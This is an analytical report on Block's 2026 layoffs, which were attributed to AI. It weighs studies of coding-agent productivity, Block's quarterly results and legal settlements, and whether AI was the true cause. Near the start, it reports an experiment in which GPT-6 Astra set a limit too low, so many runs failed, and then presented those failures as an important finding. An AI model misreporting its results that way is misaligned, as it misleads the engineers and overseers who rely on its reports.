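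Models do worse when nobody has defined the task for them. Epoch AI gave leading models some of its regular work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

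The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code ran properly, but an engineer who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of both leaders. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest in its combined scores. The tasks came from a research group's work rather than ordinary software engineering, where tests can catch many mistakes. The findings are still relevant to engineers, who also have to plan projects and notice when a result makes no sense.

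The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, including web apps, data analysis and many kinds of design. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work to decide whether a client would accept them. The best agent at the index's launch completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, which still left more than four fifths of the projects below that standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

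### From writing code to specifying and checking it

AI now writes most new code at some large software companies. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

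These percentages measure who typed the code, not how much labour the company saved. An engineer may spend an hour explaining a change to an agent and another hour checking it. A senior engineer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding job often needed five to ten prompts to clarify the task and several more to report errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer used the waiting time to review other people's work, read design documents or attend meetings.

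Other engineers had started work they would once have avoided. One had an agent split a huge test project into five files, with AI writing nearly all the code. Another was running several jobs at once, including documentation, prototypes and tools for the team. Murphy-Hill and colleagues collected these comments from people who had attended an internal event about coding agents, so these engineers probably liked the tools more than most do.

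Managers have also returned to coding. Managers in He and colleagues' study submitted 86% more pull requests after they started using AI, about twice the increase among senior engineers. This fits Dorsey's plan for "player-coaches". But most of the managers had written little code before, so a large percentage increase could mean only a few more changes.

### Vacancies and junior engineers

Citadel Securities, arguing against Citrini, cited a rise in job advertisements for engineers, which suggests that companies were still looking for them when Block made its cuts. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment, because a company may advertise to replace some of the people who leave while its workforce shrinks. The rise also came before most of the year's improvement in coding agents.

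Companies can reduce engineering jobs without layoffs by not filling posts. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, requires teams to show why AI can't do the work before they ask for more staff. Such rules are likely to first affect people entering the profession, because they have no job to keep.

The company in He and colleagues' study seems to have used AI to build more software. Its pull requests tripled while output per active developer doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the new contributors may have been managers or other existing staff, so this doesn't prove that the company hired more engineers, but it clearly didn't use AI to produce the same amount of software with half the people.

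It's unclear whether AI makes junior engineers less useful, though they do seem to benefit from using it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, junior engineers gained 27% from using AI and senior engineers gained 42%, but the difference could be due to chance. At Microsoft, junior engineers gained more than mid-level ones.

The greater worry is whether engineers will be able to check what agents produce. An experienced engineer at Microsoft thought that agents suited people who could divide up a job and judge the results, and doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use them as effectively. Engineers have traditionally learned to judge code partly by writing simple code, and agents now write much of it. A company that hires no juniors saves money immediately, but in a few years it will have to recruit its senior engineers from companies that did hire juniors.

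### How large a cut the evidence could justify

The table converts the main results into staff cuts. It assumes that a pull request is worth as much as before and that everyone in engineering gains equally.

| Estimate | Rise in output per engineer | Possible cut, same output | Possible cut, 20% more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, agents added to older AI tools | 24% | 19% | 3% |
| He and colleagues, lower estimate | 46% | 32% | 18% |
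| He and colleagues, if AI caused the whole rise | 109% | 52% | 43% |

If Block's need for new software grew by 20% in a year, about as fast as its gross profit, it would still need almost as many engineers as before, even with a productivity gain like Microsoft's (last column).

Most companies should expect less than the lower two rows show, because He and colleagues studied a company with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, and regard their estimates as closer to an upper limit than an average. Cutting staff also removes reviewers. A company that cut 32% of its engineers and kept its output the same would give each remaining reviewer 46% more code to check. However, the table's data end in April 2026, and agents have improved since.

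On the evidence available by December 2026, a company that uses agents heavily and doesn't need to build much more than before could therefore defend cutting its engineering staff by 20% to 30%. It could defend a cut of about half only by relying on the most favourable case and interpreting it as favourably as possible.

The outside evidence was weaker in February 2026. METR's new trial suggested time savings of 4% to 18%, though zero savings remained possible. The 26% gain in the older trial implied that a company could cut about 21% of its engineers without losing output. Block reportedly cut more than 40%, so each remaining engineer would have to produce at least two thirds more to keep output the same. No published study at the time supported a gain that large across a whole engineering department. Block would have needed better results than other companies were getting, further improvement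 in the tools, or less to build.

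## What happened to Block and its staff after the cuts?

Block kept growing after it cut its staff by about 40%, and its adjusted operating income nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit for the first nine months of the year fell sharply, mainly because of legal costs and severance. The company laid off more people in November, eight months after Dorsey had argued for a single large cut.

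### Results for the first three quarters

The figures below come from Block's May letter to shareholders, its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and press reports on the third quarter. Percentages are changes from the same quarter of 2025.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.91 billion (+27%) | $3.17 billion (+25%) | $3.24 billion (+22%) |
| Adjusted operating income | $728 million (+56%) | $864 million (+57%) | $923 million (+92%) |
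| Operating income | –$172 million | $447 million | about $440 million |
| Net profit | –$309 million | $89 million | $566 million |
| Product development spending | $1,039 million (+37%) | $609 million (–16%) | $636 million (–11%) |
| Losses on loans, instalment purchases and disputed transactions | $500 million (+195%) | about $606 million (+99%) | $602 million (+66%) |
| Restructuring, legal and other charges | $852 million | $369 million | $435 million |

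The figures for second-quarter losses and third-quarter operating income are estimates. The first is Block's operating expenses minus the other items, and the second is adjusted operating income minus charges and the usual amount for the declining value of acquired assets.

Block beat its own forecasts for gross profit and adjusted operating income in each of the first three quarters of 2026. It raised its forecast of 2026 gross profit each time, from $12.20 billion in February to $12.63 billion in November. It expected gross profit to grow more slowly in 2027, by 15% to $14.52 billion (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Its Rule of 40 score was about 50 or higher in every quarter, so it was well on course to meet Dorsey's target for 2026.

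Over the nine months, Block's adjusted operating income rose 68% to $2.5 billion, but its net profit fell from about $1.19 billion to $346 million. Most of the difference comes from $1.66 billion of charges that the adjusted figure leaves out, up from about $130 million a year earlier. The February cuts, in which Block laid off over 4,000 people, account for $495 million of these charges. Most of the rest is money that Block set aside for legal cases, which was more than twice the charge for the cuts.

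The price of bitcoin also affected net profit, because every quarter Block revalues the bitcoin it owns. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), the revaluation added $230 million before tax in the third quarter. Net profit that quarter was $104 million higher than a year earlier, and the larger bitcoin gain more than accounts for the increase. Operating income, which excludes bitcoin gains, rose only about $30 million over the same period.

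### How much lower payroll added to profit

Block expected the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. In the third quarter, adjusted operating income was $443 million higher than a year earlier. If Block was saving the full amount by then, as Ahuja had told analysts to expect, the payroll savings equaled 45% to 51% of the increase. Without those savings, and with everything else unchanged, adjusted operating income would have grown by about half instead of nearly doubling.

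This calculation uses Block's forecast of the saving because the company has not published the actual figure. It also assumes that Block would otherwise have kept its 2025 headcount. But Block had been shrinking for two years and had been planning a smaller cut of up to 10% before Dorsey announced the larger one, so some of the saving would probably have come anyway. The calculation does not show whether gross profit would have been higher or lower with 4,000 more employees.

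Block also seems to have spent roughly half of its payroll saving on other things. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, its gross profit rose by about $578 million, and its losses on loans and other transactions rose by $238 million. Those two changes would have increased adjusted operating income by $340 million. It rose by about $443 million, so the other $103 million must have come from lower running costs. A payroll saving of $200 million to $225 million would have cut those costs by about twice as much.

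Some of the savings went to marketing. In the second quarter, sales and marketing expenses rose 21%, and Cash App's rose 28%. Some of the money also seems to have stayed in product development, which accounted for about 71% of the restructuring charge. If that department had produced the same share of the savings, its spending would have fallen by $142 million to $160 million a quarter. In the third quarter, it fell by only about $75 million from a year earlier. Google lists $711 million for the earlier quarter, and 商傳媒 reported $636 million for the later one.

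Block gave a partial explanation in May, when it wrote that higher software and cloud costs had offset some of the fall in pay. Those costs probably include the language models that run its AI agents, though Block did not list them separately. Product development spending also rose by $27 million between the second and third quarters.

The cuts had probably not paid for themselves by the end of September. If Block saved half the full quarterly amount in the second quarter and all of it in the third, it had saved $300 million to $340 million by then, compared with a charge of $495 million. At that rate, it would recover the charge around the end of the year.

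### How much of the growth came from lending

Block's gross profit rose by $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with the first half of 2025. About two thirds of that growth, $823 million, came from financial solutions, the category that includes Cash App Borrow, Square's loans and fees for instant transfers. Block named consumer lending as the main reason for that category's increase.

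In the third quarter, Cash App as a whole provided $446 million of the $578 million increase. Block's consumer lending, including instalment purchases, grew 40% to about $19 billion. It had grown 82% in the first quarter and 59% in the second, so this source of growth was slowing. Gross profit from bitcoin products halved to $52 million, mainly because Block had lowered some of Cash App's trading fees, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026).

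Losses on loans and other transactions, which are not deducted from gross profit, rose by about $630 million in the first half and offset about three quarters of the increase in gross profit from financial solutions. The remaining $190 million or so equaled a third of the $576 million increase in adjusted operating income. This somewhat understates lending's contribution, because the losses include those on Afterpay purchases and disputed payments, and Block counts the income from those in another category. The 2025 change in how Block accounts for Borrow loans also inflated the increase in losses.

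24/7 Wall St. seems to have overstated the role of Cash App's lending when it wrote that lending drove the third-quarter rise in adjusted operating income "almost entirely". Losses offset much of the lending income, and the expected payroll saving alone equaled nearly half of the rise.

Block's losses grew 66% in the third quarter, while its lending grew 40%. The accounting change may still explain some of the difference, since Block was only partway through it a year earlier. Block said in May that customers were repaying Borrow loans about as well as it had expected. Losses were 3.16% for people who had used Borrow for up to six months and 2.67% for those who had used it for more than a year. Ahuja told Shaju and Srivastava that repayment was still strong in the third quarter. Total losses also stayed about level that quarter, after rising by about a fifth in the second.

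Because lending was important to Block's growth, that growth is a weaker test of how well the smaller workforce performed. A lender can expand mostly by putting up more money, and Block put $1.8 billion of capital into its lending products in the year to June. Its software already decided who could borrow, so Block did not need close to three times as many staff to triple the number of loans.

### Customers and new products

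Customers did not leave in noticeable numbers. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September, up 4% from a year earlier. Square processed $76.4 billion of payments in the third quarter, up 14% from a year earlier. Its American payments grew in the second quarter at their fastest rate in three years. The teams that visit merchants helped Square grow, as did outside sales organisations that Block signed up to sell it.

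In the second quarter, the smaller company also launched products including Cash App Tags, small chips that let people pay by tapping an everyday object, and a $40-a-month mobile phone plan. Every batch of Tags sold out within hours. Block also expanded Neighborhoods, a rewards scheme that encourages Cash App users to shop at Square merchants. Merchants in the scheme were processing payments at a rate of $1 billion a year in June, up from about $320 million in March, largely because Block had begun enrolling them automatically. Dorsey credited Neighborhoods with helping Cash App reach 60 million users.

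In August, Dorsey said Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). The launches show that about 6,000 people could at least continue with the company's plans. They are weaker evidence that Block sped up, because its much larger workforce had probably started on several of these products before February, and Neighborhoods already existed by then.

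Three quarters of good results don't rule out slower damage. A café that has trained its staff on Square's terminals and pays off a Square loan from its card sales is unlikely to leave Square just because customer support gets worse. If Block cut too many of the people who maintain its older systems, the effects might take a year or more to appear in its sales. Block reported fewer incidents per code change in the two months after the cuts, but it has published no similar measure for customer support.

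### The legal settlements

The largest of Block's settlements in 2026 was a provisional agreement to pay the US Department of Justice $764 million, which would end an investigation into its controls against money laundering. Block warned that it could not guarantee a final agreement, according to AiSeek's *Block agrees to $764 million settlement in DOJ money-laundering investigation* (2026). Block also settled with 46 states for $45 million over claims that it had misled customers about Cash App's safety.

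On 17 November, Block agreed in principle to pay about $442.5 million to shareholders who had accused it and some of its officers of breaking securities law. secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026) reports that the case covers people who bought Block's shares between February 2020 and August 2024. A court still has to approve the deal.

The three settlements total about $1.25 billion. By the end of September, Block had recorded $1.16 billion in charges other than restructuring, so it may have to record more in the fourth quarter unless insurance covers the difference.

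Block's compliance problems began when it had far more staff, so these cases are poor evidence about the effects of the layoffs. The shareholders sued in January 2025 over a period that ended 18 months before the February cuts, and Block paid state and federal regulators $255 million in 2025 over Cash App's security procedures. The cases do, however, make it riskier to run compliance with fewer people. The Justice Department's agreement would end its investigation only if Block meets its obligations, which it must now do with a smaller workforce.

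The repeated settlements are also a reason to look at Block's unadjusted profit. A company can reasonably exclude a cost from adjusted profit if it expects to pay it only once, but Block has had large legal costs in two consecutive years. Its shareholders bear those costs even when adjusted profit excludes them.

### The people who left and those who stayed

Most of the people Block laid off in February had used up their severance by autumn. Counting from the announcement, the 20-week minimum matched a recent US hire's salary until mid-July. Someone with five years at Block had enough until late August, about when the six months of health cover ended.

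Sneh Hira, who lost her job in the February cuts, compared looking for work to dating. Tech Times UK's *Laid-Off Block Worker Compares Job Hunt to Dating Apps* (2026) described promising interviews after which employers rejected her or stopped replying. Other technology companies were also cutting jobs at the time. Her account can't show whether Block's former employees had unusual difficulty, because many people look for work for months even in an ordinary year.

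Some of those who stayed did not know how the smaller company was supposed to work. Josh Bersin, who advises human resources executives, looked for details of Block's plan in the week after the announcement and found few. His article *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* cites a Business Insider report based on interviews with seven employees, none of whom could say exactly how the change would happen. Those seven were a tiny share of about 6,000 employees, and they spoke within days of the layoffs. But their confusion is understandable, because Dorsey and Botha did not publish their plan for the new organisation until more than a month after the cuts.

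There is less firm evidence about workload, which Block had warned might increase. After the cuts, the company handled more payments and made more loans with about 40% fewer people. Software does most of that work, so the growth in business doesn't show that anyone worked longer hours. Workloads would be more likely to rise in support, compliance and risk, where work tends to increase with the number of customers and disputes.

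Dorsey had admitted that Block might have cut some of the wrong roles, and rehiring would be one way to correct that. Block's May letter did not mention rehiring or give a headcount. The new jobs it described were in sales.

### The November 2026 cuts

On 4 November, the day after reporting its third-quarter results, Block told some Cash App and Square employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Business Insider saw the message and reported the cuts, and Baller Alert relayed its report. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. Block did not disclose how many jobs it was cutting and declined to comment.

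Block did not publicly describe the three groups' work. Customer operations staff usually answer customers' questions and complaints. Risk operations staff at a payments company typically review suspicious transactions and possible fraud, and learning and content staff often write help pages and training material. Much of this work consists of many similar cases, and language models can often handle the simpler ones.

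The message said that Block was cutting roles, changing some people's responsibilities and moving some teams to different managers. It mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could focus on more complex work. It did not name AI, although the "better tools" very likely include it. Dorsey had been far more direct about AI in February.

The new severance terms looked much less generous, as a comparison of the US packages shows:

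| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic severance | 20 weeks' pay | at least 7 weeks' pay |
| Addition for service | 1 week per year | 1 week per year |
| Paid period without work | not specified | 90 days |
| Health cover | 6 months | 3 months |
| Payment to help with the transition | $5,000 | $5,000 |

In November, employees had to sign and comply with a separation agreement to receive the 90 days' pay, the health cover and the $5,000. If Block paid the 90 days (nearly 13 weeks) on top of the seven weeks, someone who signed would get almost 20 weeks' pay, about the same as the February minimum. But the February restructuring charge also included notice pay, so some people in that round may have received more than 20 weeks' pay. It is clearer that Block reduced the health cover. As in February, some of the people affected would first go through a consultation process.

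Block said it had completed the February plan in the second quarter, so the November layoffs were a separate round. Eight months earlier, Dorsey had argued for a single cut, saying that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. The new layoffs are hard to reconcile with that argument. Block was growing faster than it had forecast when it made them.

A small round would contradict Dorsey less than a large one. Most companies of 6,000 people close some teams and reorganise others in a year, and without a number it is impossible to tell whether the November cuts went much beyond that. Dorsey never promised that nobody would lose a job again, but he had asked staff to accept an unusually painful cut partly because it would spare them more rounds, and some of them still received notices in November.

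The new round fits better with his claim that AI tools were improving every week. Most of the February charge was for product development staff. If the tools later became good enough to handle routine support and risk work, Block would have had a reason to cut those jobs in November that it lacked in February. But then further rounds would be likely as the tools improve. Alternatively, Block may have misjudged the size of the February cut and left too many people in those teams.

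Cutting risk operations is also particularly dangerous for Block, which had disclosed the provisional money-laundering settlement the same week. Software can clear many harmless alerts and give people more time for the suspicious ones, but if it wrongly clears a suspicious payment, there may be nobody left whose job is to recheck it.

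## Was AI the real cause?

AI was probably a real reason for Block's cuts, but much of its effect was still to come when Dorsey made them. By Block's own figures, AI had already saved enough work to account for roughly 20% to 40% of the lost jobs. The other reasons were what Dorsey expected AI to do next, a reorganisation that had begun in 2024, and ordinary cost cutting.

### What "AI washing" means

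Doubts about Dorsey's explanation spread within days. On 1 March, Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described a debate between people who feared AI would displace jobs at an unprecedented pace and cynics who thought companies were exploiting that fear to disguise ordinary cost cutting. The cynics call it AI washing when a company credits AI for job cuts it made mainly for other reasons.

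The statement that AI caused the cuts can mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | What it would mean at Block | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI was already doing the work of the people who left | Measured savings before the cuts, in the jobs that went |
| Expectation | Dorsey believed AI would soon do the work | Fast-improving tools, and plans that relied on unfinished ones |
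| Reorganisation | AI let Block run with fewer teams and managers | Fewer layers of management after the cuts |
| Pretext | Block wanted to cut costs anyway and used AI as the excuse | Plans for equally large cuts before AI improved, or cuts mainly in work AI can't do |

The cuts count as AI washing only if AI was a pretext. A chief executive who cuts jobs because of a sincere but mistaken belief about AI has made a bad decision, but AI is still the reason for it. Block cut more than 4,000 jobs, so each of the four explanations could be true for some of them. One engineer might have been cut because AI agents now write the code, while a colleague on a duplicated team would have been cut anyway.

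### Management's explanation

On the earnings call, Dorsey told analysts that AI models had become far more capable in December 2025. In a podcast that spring, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, he said the tools had been good at prototypes and new projects until December, when they became able to understand large, old codebases like Block's. His executives tried them over the holidays, and in January he asked whether they would build the company the same way if they were starting with these tools. Everyone said it would have a different size and structure.

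The executives then estimated the smallest number of people Block would need to do three things:

- keep its services running all the time;
- comply fully with its regulators;
- grow as fast as it had promised investors while rebuilding the company around AI.

They added some spare staff in case of mistakes and arrived at roughly 6,000. Dorsey admitted they had made some mistakes, as Burleigh (2026) also reported in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*.

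Dorsey's executives could answer all three of these questions without measuring how much work AI was doing. A company with no AI could ask the same questions and find that it had more people than it needed. The executives answered them with AI in mind, but the method can't show how many of the surplus jobs were surplus because of AI.

Dorsey's dates are also slightly wrong. Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’* reports that he told Wired the models behind the shift were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Both came out in early February 2026, so his executives must have used earlier models over the holidays. Those were already much better than the models of mid-2025, so the mistake doesn't undermine his general point.

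In the podcast, Dorsey put less weight on individual productivity than he had in his February letter. "I don't think this is a productivity thing," he said, calling the change structural. But Block still had to build the "world model", an AI system that would take over managers' coordinating work, and Dorsey described its predictive part as "very much a research bet". He also said that up to five people stood between him and any employee, and that he hoped to reduce this to two or three during 2026. Before the cuts, Block had limited itself to four layers below him. The company had therefore cut two fifths of its staff without yet becoming flatter. This suggests that it made the cuts more because it expected AI to make a reorganisation possible than because AI had already done so.

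Finance chief Amrita Ahuja answered the critics more directly. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Estrada in March. She cited gross profit per employee, which stayed near $500,000 while Block grew to around 13,000 people, then doubled to $1 million by 2025. Ahuja called the cuts part of "a two-year journey" of bringing AI into the company. Dorsey said the leadership went from exploring the cuts to carrying them out in less than three weeks. These accounts are compatible if Block adopted AI slowly and then quickly decided how many jobs to cut.

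Management also gave reasons that had little to do with AI. On the February call, Dorsey mentioned duplication from having built two companies inside one, and Owen Jennings, Block's business lead, mentioned "organizational debt". Jennings presumably meant the surplus teams, layers and procedures that a company accumulates as it grows. In the podcast, Dorsey said he had given Square and Cash App their own chief executives and later realised he was building a holding company. The two businesses developed different cultures and standards, and he called the result "a mess".

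### The case that Block had too many people

Will Slaughter, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, wrote on X that Block had more than tripled its staff in the three years to December 2022. He saw the cuts as undoing less than half of an "insane COVID overhiring binge" and blamed Dorsey's "managerial incompetence". Zachary Gunn, an analyst at Financial Technology Partners, told Bloomberg that the cuts had more to do with a business "bloated for so long" than with AI. Entrepreneur's *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* reported that Block's shares had fallen 40% since early 2025, which put pressure on the company to reduce costs.

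The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* made a similar case from Block's own documents. It cited Block's 2023 headcount cap and its 2024 efforts to merge duplicated teams, and concluded that Dorsey was "at least partially" AI washing. It also argued that he was careless to cite AI first, because admitting to overhiring first would have caused less anxiety about jobs.

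Dorsey admitted to overhiring only after critics raised it. He wrote on X that Block had "over-hired during COVID", partly because he had built separate structures for Square and Cash App, and that it had corrected this in 2024. He argued that blaming overhiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a company that had expanded into lending, banking and instalment payments. eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* reports that he also said Block was aiming for more than $2 million of gross profit per person, four times its level before the pandemic.

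Dorsey and Jennings still gave duplication as a reason for the cuts in 2026, which suggests that Block's 2024 reorganisation had not fully removed it. Block had probably changed who reported to whom but kept many of the overlapping jobs and systems. If so, some of the February cuts completed that reorganisation, and Block could have made them without AI.

Ahuja's figures don't rule out overhiring. When a software company's gross profit triples, gross profit per employee usually rises, because the same software can serve more customers. Block's didn't, and after inflation it fell. Overhiring would produce this pattern. Much of the later improvement also came before the AI tools that Dorsey credits. Gross profit per employee rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024, but Ahuja told Estrada that staff had used goose for only about 18 months by March 2026, or since roughly September 2024.

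The critics' explanation, that Block was undoing its pandemic hiring, also doesn't by itself account for cuts this deep. Block could have matched its 2019 gross profit per employee in 2025 with about 21,000 people, twice as many as it employed. It was also already 1,800 people below Dorsey's cap. With 6,000 people, it would have generated about $1.7 million of gross profit per employee on 2025 results, three and a half times the 2019 figure.

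Gross profit exaggerates this point, since a growing share of it came from loans that need few extra staff. Some of the headcount growth also came from acquisitions, of which Calcalist named the $29 billion purchase of Afterpay as the most notable. Afterpay brought its own engineers, support staff and managers, so Block could have ended up with overlapping teams even without careless hiring.

### How Block compared with other payment companies

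Dorsey told Wired that the cuts were not an attempt to fix costs and revenue per employee, "because we were already ahead of all of our peers". But a former Square employee recalled in *In Retrospect* that managers had to consider revenue per employee well before the company went public, and that Square lagged behind the best technology companies. Both could be right, since the former employee was describing Square more than a decade ago and comparing it with technology companies in general.

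PayPal is Block's closest large rival. It had about 24,400 employees at the end of 2024 and made about $14.7 billion that year after payment costs and losses on loans and transactions, or roughly $600,000 per employee. Block's gross profit minus its losses was about $8.1 billion in the same year, or roughly $710,000 per employee. At PayPal's ratio, Block would have needed about 15,000 people in 2025, but it had 10,205.

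Dorsey's claim therefore holds when Block is compared with PayPal, and Block was not unusually overstaffed by that standard. But PayPal might have had too many people as well. Their businesses also differ, since PayPal has far more customers outside the United States and Block earns more from lending. The comparison is evidence against the idea that Block had to cut 40% of its staff to catch up with its rivals, but it doesn't show that Block needed all 10,205 people.

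### What current and former employees said

Aaron Zamost ran communications at Block from 2015 to 2020. In *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren't What They Seem*, a New York Times article excerpted on beSpacific, he traced the duplicated teams to "turf wars" between executives and thought these explained why the headcount had tripled. Former colleagues told him that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles, which looked to him like "standard prioritization and cost management".

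Zamost wrote that nobody, including Block, knew whether AI was the true cause, and he did not accuse Dorsey of lying. He thought Dorsey sees the world as an engineer, and that an engineer who had seen AI coding tools improve dramatically could easily conclude that AI would soon transform everyone else's work too. He compared the cuts to Dorsey's early bets on bitcoin and on closing offices at the start of the pandemic. He also thought established technology companies were under immense pressure to prove their AI credentials. Most of his account suggests that Dorsey was making a sincere bet on what AI would do, rather than using it as a pretext. However, Zamost had left Block more than five years earlier and knew about the latest cuts only secondhand.

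Naoko Takeda, a data scientist, kept her job in the cuts and then resigned. Block had offered her a 75% pay rise to stay, or 90% with a one-time bonus. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had watched Block "discard half of my peers and double my pay". Mewayz's *This Block employee survived the ‘Thanos snap’* reported her complaint that Block had pushed AI on everyone, although she had seen only "very limited gains in productivity".

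Gizmodo inferred that Block would save little on payroll if others received offers like Takeda's. The arithmetic is right, since paying 6,000 people 75% more would cost as much as paying 10,500 people their old salaries. But Block expected to save $800 million to $900 million a year, close to the full pay of the people it cut, so such offers must have been rare. They still suggest that Block thought it could not easily replace certain people with AI or other workers.

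Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a data analyst who lost his job after nearly four years at Block, supported Dorsey's account. "Working at Block, I saw how AI was automating tasks away," he wrote in Briefly's *I'm a data analyst who survived 3 rounds of layoffs at Block*. He had suspected that the company would eventually cut people because of AI, but not so soon. He had no obvious reason to flatter the company that had just dismissed him, and Takeda gave up a large pay rise when she left. They worked in similar fields but disagreed about how much AI had changed work at Block, perhaps because their teams used it differently.

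Ahuja acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term. This is some evidence that AI was not already doing the jobs of everyone who left, since otherwise there would have been little extra work to share out.

### Which jobs Block cut

A full list of the jobs cut would be the best test of whether AI replaced the workers, because AI was much better at some kinds of work than others. Block has not published one, and the official layoff notices are little help. The federal WARN Act usually requires large American employers to give workers and the state 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. WARNTracker's *47 WARN Layoff Notices for Block from Jan 2024 to Apr 2026* lists only two notices for the February cuts, covering 61 people in Colorado and 83 in Arizona. That is about 3% of the total, and the notices give no job titles. The list is clearly incomplete, since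 it has no California notice for February 2026 but covers 240 people there in March 2025.

In Block's accounts, about 71% of the restructuring charge was for product development, the department with the engineers and designers. This is consistent with AI replacing workers, because coding was the work for which Block had measured savings. It is also consistent with Block cutting duplicate teams, since separate structures for Square and Cash App would have meant two sets of engineers.

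Some of the other cuts are hard to explain as AI replacing workers. There is no sign that Block had automated its policy or diversity work, and although an AI model can draft a briefing on payments law, it can't meet a regulator. Estrada reported that Block also cut an applied AI engineer who had worked on goose. AI agents may have sped up that engineer's work too, but a company that expected to depend on goose would usually want to keep people who could improve it.

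Block's figures allow a rough estimate of how many jobs AI had already replaced. If each departing person in product development cost one and a half times as much as someone elsewhere, the department would account for about 62% of the cuts, or 2,600 people. If Block also cut the department by the same 41% as the whole company, the department had employed about 6,300 people.

Block reported in February that code per engineer had risen 40%. With that gain, the department could produce the same amount of software with about 1,800 fewer people, a 29% reduction. If Block wanted 20% more software, the department could cut about 900 people, or 14%. AI replacing workers could therefore explain about 900 to 1,800 of the 4,205 job cuts, or 21% to 43%.

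This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that designers and product managers gained as much as engineers, or too low, because it leaves out any work that AI saved in support, risk or finance. Block published no measurements for those departments, so the lower and upper figures could both be quite inaccurate. Even so, to explain the whole cut, AI would have to have replaced a far larger share of the work outside engineering than inside it.

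### Whether the timing fits

When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey told staff that the purpose was not to replace people with AI, according to LayoffCheck's *Block Layoffs*. Investors were already enthusiastic about AI, so he could have used it as an excuse then. Because he didn't, his AI explanation for the February 2026 cuts is somewhat more believable.

In early February 2026, as Block began dismissing up to 10% of its staff in stages, Dorsey gave yet another reason for cuts. He said they were for performance and complained of "a sizable portion of our population that have been phoning it in". Gizmodo noted that he apparently didn't mention AI, even though the tools he later credited were already available. Yet by his own account, he had been discussing since January how AI would change the company's size.

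There are innocent explanations. Block reviewed performance every year, and Dorsey kept the discussion of the larger cut within a very small group. If the leadership took just under three weeks to decide, it began seriously considering the larger cut around 6 February, a day before Mascarenhas and Mason reported the smaller one. The two plans may have overlapped without most managers knowing about the larger one.

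The jump from 10% to 40% is the best evidence that AI wasn't simply a pretext. Overhiring and duplicated teams had existed for years, and neither got worse in February, so something else must have persuaded Dorsey to cut four times as many people. Better AI models are an obvious explanation, as the two he named had only just come out. But investors were also selling software shares that month because of fears about AI, and Block's shares were already weak. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) connected Block's restructuring since 2024 with its lagging share price. Dorsey may have believed in the tools and also seen that investors would welcome a company that acted on that belief.

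Dorsey probably would have cut many of these jobs eventually. He told the podcast that without one large cut, he imagined reducing the staff by 10% or 20% every year. At 10% a year, Block would have taken about five years to shrink from 10,205 people to 6,000, and at 20% it would have fallen below 6,000 in the third year. He didn't say how many of those yearly cuts he would have blamed on AI. For at least some of the people who left, AI may mainly have affected when they lost their jobs.

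### Why good results don't settle the question

After the cuts, Block's gross profit kept growing and the company continued to launch products. Dorsey's supporters can take this as proof that AI was doing the work, and his critics as proof that Block never needed the people, since a smaller company would be expected to keep running in either case.

Entrepreneur Marcelo Lima, who also thought Block "massively bloated", noted that Dorsey had once run Twitter. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he cut most of its staff, and the service stayed online without AI agents to replace them. This shows that a technology company can lose far more than 40% of its staff and keep its main product working, although Twitter also lost much of its advertising income, partly for reasons other than the cuts.

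The total amount of code Block produced is a better way to tell the explanations apart. If the people who left had contributed nothing, the total would have stayed the same, but Block's figures imply that it rose by about half. Removing surplus staff wouldn't cause that increase, except perhaps by reducing meetings and delays. AI very likely contributed, unless engineers were splitting their work into smaller changes.

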